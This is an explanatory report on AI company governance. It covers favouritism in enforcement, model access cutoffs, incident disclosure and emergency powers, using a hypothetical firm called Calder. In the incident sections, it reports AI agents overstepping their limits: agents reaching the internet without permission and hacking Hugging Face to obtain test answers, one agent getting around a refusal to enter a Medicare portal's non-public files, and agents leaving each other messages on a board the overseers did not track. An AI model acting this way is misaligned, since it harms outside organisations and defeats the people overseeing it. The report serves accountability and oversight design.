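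Meta judged the cross-check programme by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that later reviewers cleared. This rate ranged from 30 to 90 per cent over a year. It included both corrected mistakes and favours, which Meta could have distinguished by asking reviewers who did not know who wrote the posts to judge a sample again. The company gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

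A separate mechanism, called "technical corrections", went further by automatically blocking enforcement of a particular rule against a particular account, about a thousand times a day. Meta admitted that different teams had in the past given the same account different corrections, which together shielded it from a wide range of rules. According to Meta, nobody had planned this or was in a position to notice it.

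#### What Meta changed

In its reply, Meta said it would fully implement 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations and partly implement 15. It declined five and promised to study one. It agreed to publish each year the number of accounts with technical corrections and to search for unintended corrections. It would not label protected accounts or let users apply for protection.

The Board had also wanted more than one employee involved in adding a name. Meta replied that this would divert staff from urgent work, and offered yearly audits and quality checks instead. A second approver could stop a favour that an audit might find only months after it began. Meta's objection has some force for a list of 660,000, but much less for a company like Calder that might grant a few dozen exceptions a year.

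The Oversight Board later reported that Meta had cleared the backlogs and cut the enforcement exemption list by more than half. In March 2025, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company asked the Board how to extend cross-check to more users. It then invested further in a system that sends cases back for a majority vote, depending on factors such as a post's reach and potential harm. This addresses the underlying problem more directly, since ordinary users also lose posts by mistake. But Meta still does not disclose who is protected. People can ask to leave the list, but Meta will not confirm whether they were on it.

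### Who gets access to a model

AI companies can treat business customers differently by deciding which ones may use a model. Windsurf sells a coding tool that runs on several companies' models. In June 2025, it announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf withdrew direct access from its free users, who could still use the models with their own API keys.

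Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan publicly explained the decision after Windsurf complained. *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the main reason was news that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Kaplan thought it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and added that computing power was short. *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (van Klinken, 2025) noted that nobody had confirmed the purchase.

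A shortage explains why Anthropic had to ration capacity, but not why it cut Windsurf's. The American Bazaar noted that three other coding tools seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf did not. The decision therefore rested mainly on a reported sale. That sale fell through, Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought Windsurf instead, and by 16 July Windsurf's paid users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic could have told Windsurf that access would end if the sale closed, which would have given Windsurf a definite fact to dispute. Neither Windsurf's statement nor Kaplan's reported remarks mention an appeal.

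OpenAI gave Cursor, a competing coding tool, more notice. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days later, which OpenAI said was the longest notice its contract provided for. OpenAI would not supply any future models in the meantime. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

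OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. The notice does not mention an appeal. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own keys.

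OpenAI's reasons are easier to review than Anthropic's because they refer to a contract clause and past events that someone could check. But OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of any wrongdoing, and IDC, a market research firm, argues that the withdrawal strengthens OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. A real fear of breaches and a wish to weaken a competitor could each have led to the same decision. To tell which mattered more, a reviewer would want to know how OpenAI had treated customers whose owners had broken its terms but did not compete with it.

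A company may have good commercial reasons for refusing to supply a competitor. If Calder refuses for such reasons, its record should state them. If staff present the refusal as a safety measure, their later safety decisions will be harder to believe.

Other access decisions loosen restrictions for customers who pass a check. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy allowed trusted users to get a model with reduced safeguards if vetting, monitoring and other controls gave equivalent protection. In February 2026, OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, under which security professionals who verify their identity would get fewer refusals. Such programmes are sensible because people who defend computer systems need to understand attacks. But the programmes also let staff decide who gets valuable access. Published entry conditions give applicants fair notice, but a rejected applicant also needs to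 know which condition it failed, on what evidence, and who can reconsider the decision.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It covers hosting services, which store information that users supply. If a host removes a user's material or suspends an account because the material is illegal or breaks the host's terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. Hosts must also apply their terms objectively and proportionately, which comes close to a duty to treat like cases alike.

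Online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread users' material to the public, have further duties unless they are small. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and may not use software alone to decide them. Users can also take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator, but its decision binds neither side. These duties apply to Facebook, and Meta has reported under the Act on its moderation there.

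Regulation 2019/1150, which has applied since July 2020, protects businesses that reach consumers through an intermediary such as an online marketplace or app store. An intermediary that restricts or suspends a business must give its reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. If it ends the service entirely, it must give its reasons at least 30 days ahead, with exceptions for cases such as repeated breaches. Larger intermediaries must also handle complaints and name mediators. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the regulation, with a transitional period for some provisions, so anyone relying on it should first check whether the repeal has become law.

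Most sales of AI models seem to fall outside both laws, because a company that sells access to a model does not usually publish its customers' material or bring sellers and consumers together. A chatbot that stores its users' conversations might count as a host, and a public shop for customised chatbots comes closer to meeting both laws' definitions. Neither law would have helped Windsurf or Cursor much. The Digital Services Act requires reasons for restrictions based on material the customer supplied, but these companies lost access because of who owned them or might soon own them. The 2019 regulation protects businesses established in the EU that sell to consumers there through an intermediary.

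Appeal rights against an AI company therefore depend largely on its contracts. Calder could write the European duties into its contracts by promising reasons for every restriction, 30 days' notice before ending a service, and an appeal to someone who took no part in the decision and can reverse it. An outside mediator could hear any remaining disputes. An emergency suspension could take effect immediately, with reasons given afterwards.

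### Testing with matched cases

The team may favour important customers even if each decision looks reasonable on its own, perhaps because its members look harder for excuses when a customer brings in more money. Calder can test for this by preparing two versions of each of 200 past cases, identical except that one describes the customer as small and the other as a major account. Software assigns the versions at random to different reviewers, who do not know they are part of a test.

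Suppose the reviewers reach the same decision on 186 pairs and different decisions on 14. In 12 of the 14, the major account gets the milder treatment. If importance made no difference, each of these 14 pairs would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. There are 91 ways for exactly 12 tosses out of 14 to come up heads, 14 ways for 13 and one way for all 14. The chance of 12 or more is therefore

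(91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 106 / 16,384 ≈ 0.0065.

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.013. This calculation is an exact McNemar test, which leaves out the 186 pairs with matching decisions because they favour neither version.

A team that ignored importance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 77 such tests, so the result is good evidence that importance influenced these decisions. The chance that the team is biased also depends on how likely bias was before the test, so the result does not mean that this chance is 98.7 per cent. The effect is modest, at a net ten cases in 200, or 5 per cent. With only 14 pairs, the true share favouring the major account could plausibly be anywhere between 57 and 98 per cent.

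The result also does not show that anyone acted in bad faith, since reviewers may have believed that the company wanted them to be careful with large accounts. The preference may even be partly justified, because suspending a hospital group could harm patients. A rule might reasonably take account of that harm, but then it should mention it, and the two versions should differ only in how much the customer pays.

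The test could also miss real favouritism. Reviewers reading a written case do not get a call from the sales director, and they never see customers whom staff do not report. Too few disagreements can also hide a bias. If only five pairs had differed and all five had favoured the major account, the p-value would have been 2/2⁵, or about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Calder should therefore use borderline cases, where reviewers are more likely to disagree. It should also fix the number of cases in advance, because a team that keeps testing until it gets a striking result will eventually get one by chance.

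### The exception register

Some customers ought to get different treatment. An exception register lists every case in which the company waived a rule, with the reason, the approver and an end date. Calder's register also records how other customers fared when they asked for the same thing:

| Customer | Rule waived | Reason | Approver | Ends | Others who asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital | Filter on drug doses | Verified clinicians need the doses | Lind | 30 June | Two hospitals; both got it |
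| Large retailer | Limit on automated messages | "Key account" | Lind, at the sales director's request | No date | Nine small retailers; none got it |
| Security firm | Filter on attack code | Tests its clients' systems with their consent | Osei | 31 December | Four firms; three got it, one failed vetting |

An auditor can tell justified differences from favours by reading each reason without the customer's name and asking who else it fits. The hospital's reason fits other hospitals, and they got the same exemption. "Key account" describes only what the retailer pays. There may be a better reason, for example that the retailer sends delivery notices that shoppers have requested. If so, Calder should exempt delivery notices for every retailer and would no longer need the entry.

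Meta's technical corrections show why someone should also sort the register by customer. Two waivers that seem harmless separately may together leave a customer with hardly any rules. The register also has to be complete. Calder can ensure this by having its software reject any waiver without an entry number and restore the normal setting on the end date. A waiver whose entry has no end date, like the retailer's, would then not take effect. Meta made most cross-check listings expire after a year by default, but exempted the civic and government category, which includes some of the most powerful users.

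### When explanations help abusers

Staff who enforce rules often object that explaining the rules teaches people to evade them, which is true of some details. Meta gave this reason for not publishing its detailed criteria for cross-check, and argued that labels on protected accounts would attract attackers. If Calder tells a spammer that its filter reacts to 500 identical messages an hour, he will send 499. But telling him which rule he broke, and with which messages, reveals much less, because he already knows what he sent. Publishing the yearly number of exceptions doesn't help him at all.

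When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it hid one restriction from users. If a user asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models, the company's safeguards weakened the answer. Requests about biology and cybersecurity went to a less powerful model, with a visible notice. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the only disclosure of the hidden restriction was a paragraph in a 319-page document. Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms, and secrecy would presumably have made it harder for them to work around.

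Secrecy also affected honest users, who could not tell a weakened answer from the model's best attempt and so had no reason to appeal or try another tool. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, which at Calder's volume would be 900 messages a day. Within about a day of the release, after sharp criticism from researchers, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the safeguards, but users can report a mistaken refusal once they can see it.

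Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was restricting for others. A company may have reason to trust its own staff more than strangers, but its own use is still an exception, and the company should record it in its register of exceptions.

The person who hears appeals should see the detection thresholds that Calder keeps from customers. Some evidence needs similar care, such as a report of abuse from one of the customer's own employees. Calder can leave the employee's name out of the notice, but the person hearing the appeal must see the full report. Otherwise, an operator could invent an informant to justify a suspension.

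## Make sure incidents are reported

A company whose computers Calder's coding agent has broken into may not know until Calder tells it, whereas a customer whose account Calder suspends knows about it and can appeal. The decision to tell the company often falls to somebody who would take the blame.

An incident that somebody inside knows about but hides looks the same from outside as one that nobody has detected. Detection can fail because nobody looked or because nobody understood what they saw. Better monitoring helps with undetected incidents but does little about a manager who knows and stays silent. An investigator should therefore find out when somebody first knew, and measure the delays before and after that moment separately.

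### How incidents stay quiet

A company can define "incident" narrowly enough to exclude embarrassing events. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site. Reuters reported in early September that company officials knew about the takeover and chose not to disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Both points may be true, but OpenAI was judging its conduct by a definition it had chosen itself.

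Staff can also delay classifying an event. If the deadline for a report starts when a manager declares an incident, it doesn't start while the manager keeps calling the event an anomaly under review. The manager may be acting in good faith, since careful people like to have the facts first.

Legal privilege keeps communications between a client and a lawyer confidential so that clients can get frank advice. A company may have its lawyers commission the investigation of an incident and then argue that privilege covers the findings. Courts sometimes reject this argument, as in 2020, when a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a forensic report on its data breach. Calder should keep the timeline and logs in an ordinary file and use a separate, privileged file only for legal advice.

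Fear of discipline keeps staff quiet too. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists bypassing access controls as misconduct, but also unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media. Companies have good reasons to forbid leaks, but an employee whose managers do nothing then needs a lawful way to report the problem outside the company.

Operators can destroy evidence deliberately by deleting log entries, or accidentally through a hurried repair. In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt an internal server that its agents had overloaded. The rebuild wiped the messages the agents had been leaving there for one another, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. Calder should copy a damaged system before repairing it.

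A company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, and can then truthfully say that it knows of none. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing about 50,000 terabytes of data for past misbehaviour by its models, and had informed more than 100 organisations. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no breaches of Australian government sites. That deserves some weight because the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts, although it was checking itself.

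### Uber's 2016 breach

In November 2016, hackers told Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, that they had stolen company data. They had records of about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

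New management disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed Sullivan. In October 2022 a federal jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and acting to conceal it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and he lost his appeal in 2025.

A late report alone would not have been enough for the case against Sullivan, but prosecutors also had evidence of what he knew and what he did to hide it. The case also depended on an active federal investigation, so it does not mean that every executive who stays silent about a breach commits a crime. The chief executive at the time knew of the payment but was not charged.

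### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent in a training run first reaches the internet without permission |
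| Late May | An OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access and agents exchanging messages |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents start running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, not yet knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
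| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| By 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and on 21 July the public |

On these dates, OpenAI took eight days to notice anything and about one more to identify its own agents, then told Hugging Face and the public within roughly a day. Most of the delay came from failing to detect the intrusion. Hugging Face had already found it and started to contain it, so OpenAI's notice came too late to serve as a warning, but it did tell Hugging Face who was responsible.

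The late-May sighting is harder to assess. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, and that it is still reviewing how this happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The team may not have understood what it saw, or it may have reported the problem to someone who took no further action. In either case, the team would not have been hiding the attack, because it had not yet happened.

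Outside investigators could not settle the question. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes late May and the days when OpenAI made the connection and decided what to say.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to get the answers to the test and that no human directed them to attack anyone. It does not accuse any employee of wrongdoing.

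### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency that operates Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare, also ran a website with statistics on health spending. An OpenAI agent researching that spending had a request refused but got into the site's non-public files anyway.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access to non-public files |
| August | OpenAI learns of it while reviewing past activity |
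| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the national cyber security centre |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises to a parliamentary inquiry |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the dates of OpenAI's discovery and email. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) explains how the email reached the cyber centre. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a spokesperson described the material as aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said the agent had also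 written files to an internal server.

OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the access. It did not know about the access for the first 44 to 74 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. It then chose to wait another 10 to 40 days before telling Australia, whereas the delay over Hugging Face was not a choice.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to learn more of the facts first, and now thought it better to inform people even with partial information. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says the company did not go to ministers because staff saw the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts. That may explain why OpenAI chose the agency it did, but it hardly explains why it used a general mailbox.

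OpenAI reported the breach itself, which is evidence against a plan to hide it. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. However, OpenAI sent the email within days of the Reuters story about the German wiki, when it could expect closer scrutiny. The timing is consistent with either worry about exposure or a review that had just reached its conclusions. Kwon's reported testimony does not identify who decided to wait. Internal messages from August could show whether anyone discussed keeping quiet.

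Under its new practice, OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Kwon credited live monitoring of training runs, so part of the improvement came from OpenAI detecting the breach sooner.

### Staff warnings at OpenAI

The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attacks, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the article, which DT Next reprinted, the executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. The employees said no extra security measures followed. They also said managers had long brushed questions aside or acted on them too slowly.

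OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. He said it had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised, but recognised "a need to move faster". The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its reporters had seen some of the messages, so the memories of two anonymous people are not the only evidence of the warnings. The account of what OpenAI failed to do afterwards is less well supported.

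If the report is right, the executives received the warning and overruled it. The employees were describing a risk, so this was different from concealing an incident. But the executives also had a release date to meet, and an ordinary reporting channel would have delivered the emails to the same people.

Outsiders also had trouble getting their reports acted on. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, said his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official bug programme until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw, but someone without those contacts might have waited longer.

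### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident", which is any of four things:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
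- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

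According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. Its deadline is shorter, and the governor's office gave it as 72 hours when it announced the law in December 2025. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". These are failures that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds fixed deadlines to this general duty and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

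| Rule | Deadline and recipient | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, to California's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Arguable; if covered, due by 4 August | Almost certainly not covered |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, to the state | Not in force until 1 January 2027 | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |
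| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Unclear, especially for a model used only internally | Probably not covered |
| EU code of practice | After learning of the model's involvement: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | If covered as a cybersecurity breach, due by 25 July | Unclear; if covered, due by 5 September at the latest |

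The dates for Hugging Face count from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI has signed the code, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the safety framework that both the code and the California law require.

Under SB 53, the attack could fall only into the fourth category, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state could argue that the agents evaded OpenAI's controls during a hacking test, not one designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a flaw is not deception, or that the attack did not demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Its public statement on 21 July would not count as a report to the state office. Reports to that office are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot simply request a copy to see whether OpenAI filed one.

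The German wiki incident fits the EU code even less well. The code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harms, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident is not clearly either.

These rules also do not cover most of the misuse privileged operators could commit. If a Calder engineer secretly trained the model to favour a friend's shop, this would be an unauthorised modification of the weights, but California would require a report only if it led to death or injury. Changing the system prompt would not even count as modifying the weights.

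None of the four rules contains a general duty to tell the victim. Even if a report had been filed on time under each rule, Services Australia might still not have known about the incident unless an authority told it. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a law should require notice to the affected organisation as well as to the government.

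### Taking the decision away from the person at fault

OpenAI published a voluntary reporting framework on 16 September 2026. Any employee may flag a case, and the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The deadlines therefore do not apply to the kind of case in which delay does the most harm.

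The framework also leaves management to decide whether a case needs further investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders make this decision. One of the first six cases OpenAI published dated from October 2025, so the public learned of it about eleven months later.

Calder can go further by making escalation automatic. Its software would open a numbered case in the tamper-evident log whenever an alarm of a listed kind went off or an employee filed a report. The list would describe facts and leave judgments of seriousness for later:

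- a program or employee reached an outside system without permission
- someone changed the prompt, the weights or a filter without approval
- log entries are missing
- a customer or outside researcher reports a serious fault.

Each case would go to a reporting officer and, if still open after 24 hours, to a committee of the board. Only the officer could close it, and would have to give a written reason. The legal and internal deadlines would run from the time the case was opened, so nobody could delay them by arguing about what to call it. Under this rule, OpenAI's team would have opened a case in late May, because it saw internet access that was forbidden. The officer might have misjudged it too, but the people responding to the outage on 5 July could have found the case.

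The reporting officer must work outside the product line, because its managers lose sales or miss release dates when an incident becomes public. At Calder, the board committee would appoint the officer, set the officer's salary and have to approve any dismissal. The officer would speak to the committee without executives in the room. If a case concerned the officer, software would send it directly to the committee's chair.

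SB 53 requires part of this design. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send them monthly updates on any investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, except when a report accuses one of them.

SB 53 also forbids developers to punish employees for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the Act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. That list does not include journalists, so the employees who spoke to the Times could not count on this provision. It also covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who noticed a hidden line in the prompt would have to rely on California's general whistleblower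 law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. In the EU, whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Protecting employees from retaliation lets them raise warnings, but it does not require anyone to act on them. If executives reject a safety warning, Calder's software should therefore send the warning and their written answer to the board committee. The executives may be right to refuse, since not every warning justifies a delay, but they would have to give their reasons to a committee that does not share their deadline.

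Penalties for false statements cover cases that escalation can't, such as an officer and an executive agreeing on a misleading account. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. Sullivan's conviction probably frightens executives more, because it was personal. But harsh penalties for what people knew can encourage them to avoid finding out. The company should therefore also face penalties for failing to monitor, and an employee who promptly reports an honest mistake should not be punished for the report.

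### Regular reports on models used internally

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers also write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model inside the company. In it, they would explain why this use is safe. Companies often use their best models for weeks or months before release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a report written only for public launches would not have covered it.

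Under the proposal, the developer would report on the means, motive and opportunity for two threats, misbehaving AI and malicious insiders. For insiders, means are what an employee could do with the internal model but not with a public one. Evidence on motive includes how the company vets staff and how often staff break security rules. Opportunity covers how many people have each level of access and how the company monitors them.

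Delaney and colleagues want the material on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public description of the defences could help an employee defeat them. The rest could go in a public summary. They designed the format to satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code together. The two American laws already call for summaries of internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but they set no minimum standard for the safeguards themselves and mostly require a company to follow its own plan.

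A report in this format would have required OpenAI to describe, before the tests or soon after they began, what its test models could reach and who was watching them. Readers might have spotted the gap that worried the two employees. But the company would write the report itself, and it cannot describe a weakness it doesn't know about. A low count of insider violations means little without the results of planted tests, so regulators should ask for those too.

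### Early reports, mistakes and overload

Early reports will often contain errors. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the main model as "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was an internal prototype never intended for release, and added that agents had used four accounts on other services during the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was responsible, but could already advise users to replace their access tokens. Waiting until the facts were complete would not have served readers better in either case.

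The right moment to warn a victim depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking a warning costs the recipient $5,000, and that a week's earlier notice of a real intrusion saves $200,000. If p is the chance that the intrusion is real, the warning is worth sending when

p × 200,000 > 5,000,

that is, when p is above 2.5 per cent. A company that waits until it is nearly certain is saving itself embarrassment at the victim's expense.

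That doesn't justify forwarding every alarm. Suppose Calder's monitors raise 2,000 alarms a year about outside systems, of which 20 are real. Each alarm then has a 1 per cent chance of being real, which is below the threshold, and recipients of so many false warnings would soon stop reading them. Suppose staff then review the alarms, keeping 19 of the 20 real ones and discarding 95 per cent of the false ones. Of the 118 that remain, about 16 per cent are real, well above the threshold. The reporting officer should recheck a sample of the discarded alarms, since one of them was real and a dishonest reviewer could discard others on purpose.

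Victims, regulators and the public also need different information at different times. The victim needs a short warning within a day or two that says what Calder knows and what it is still checking. Calder should send it to a named security contact and confirm it by telephone. A regulator needs the same facts in a standard form. The EU code allows for this with a first report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The public needs to hear promptly that an incident happened, but the technical details can wait until the victim has repaired the flaw.

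Corrections to incident reports should stay visible. OpenAI put its dated updates above the original statement and left the old wording in place, so readers can see what changed. Calder should likewise keep each version of a report in its log. Staff will report sooner if readers can tell an honest early mistake from a story that somebody quietly rewrote.

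## Write emergency powers that are narrow and expire

Warning a victim does little good while the agent that broke in is still running. Somebody has to stop it, but at three in the morning the approver chosen by Calder's release program may be asleep, and waiting for him prolongs the harm. If the company doesn't plan for this, engineers will find their own ways around the approvals, and investigators will struggle to tell those shortcuts from misuse.

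An emergency power is authority to act without the normal approvals when a stated kind of emergency occurs. On a computer system, it is usually break-glass access, named after the fire alarm behind a pane of glass. It is normally closed, but when someone invokes it, it opens at once and raises an alarm.

### The parts of a bounded power

The rule should start by describing the event that permits use of the power, specifically enough that an outsider could later check whether it happened. "The chatbot is telling people to take dangerous doses" is specific enough, but "serious risk to the company" is not. The rule should also name who holds the power and list the acts it permits, because a fault in one part of the platform doesn't justify access to the rest. The power should expire after a fixed time, even if everyone forgets about it, and using it should set off an alarm so that colleagues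 know while they can still object.

Someone other than the holder should decide whether to renew the power, because holders would otherwise be judging their own need. Someone uninvolved should then review what the holder did. The rule should also set the penalty for misuse in advance, since a penalty chosen afterwards may depend on how well liked the holder is.

### Stopping, restoring and changing

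In an emergency, Calder can let one person stop part of the platform or restore an earlier version, but it should require two people to change how the platform behaves. Switching off a chatbot cannot give it a hidden preference for a friend's shop, and restoring last week's prompt brings back text that two people have already examined. A new change could contain anything, and nobody has time to test it properly in an emergency.

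The permitted stops should only reduce what the platform can do. They should not include turning off a filter, a monitor or a log, because that removes a restraint on the platform. Restoring an old version may bring back a flaw that a later one repaired, so Calder should remove such versions from the list that holders can restore.

An emergency stop can also do harm. Someone who has swallowed the wrong pills may be asking the chatbot what to do, and a security firm may be using the model to fight off an attack. A holder could also shut down a customer's service to settle a grudge. The holder should stop only the smallest part that contains the fault and tell users where else to get help.

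### Calder's rule

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The platform is injuring people, exposing private data or acting on an outside system without permission, or is about to, and normal approval would come too late |
| Holders | Two people on call, one from security and one from engineering; neither keeps the log, grants permissions or sits on the renewal panel |
| Permitted acts | Either holder may switch off a listed part or restore a listed version. Both together may make a new change, but only one that restricts the platform. Neither may touch logs, monitors or staff permissions |
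| Duration | Four hours, after which software closes the access |
| Alarm | An immediate message to everyone with production access, the reporting officer and the renewal panel, naming the holder and the trigger |
| Renewal | Four more hours, if three of the panel's five members agree |
| Review | Notice to the board within a day; a written review within a week by someone who took no part |
| Misuse | Calder reverses any act outside the rule and takes the holder off the rota; it may dismiss anyone who misuses the power deliberately or hides its use |

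The rule must also specify what happens at expiry to a part that a holder has switched off. Leaving it off lets one person close a service indefinitely by doing nothing further, but turning it back on may bring back the fault. Calder's software turns the part on again unless the panel extends the shutdown. This is tolerable because the panel is usually reachable. If each member answers the telephone 90 per cent of the time, at least three of the five will answer 99 per cent of the time. A company whose model could help someone build a weapon should instead leave the part off until its board decides.

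#### One incident

At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, a monitor reports that Calder's chatbot is telling people to double their dose of a heart medicine. Haddad, the security holder that night, opens emergency access at 2:16 and restores Friday's prompt. The wrong answers continue, because the fault is in a database of medical leaflets that an engineer updated on Saturday. At 2:31 Haddad switches off all answers about medicines. Users see a notice with the number of a poisons helpline.

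If one message in fifty concerns medicines, 2,500 such messages arrive each hour, so about 875 arrived between the alarm and the stop. Osei, the engineering holder, suggests adding a line that tells the model to ignore the leaflets. The rule would let the two of them add it, but the stop has already ended the danger, so the line can go through normal approval.

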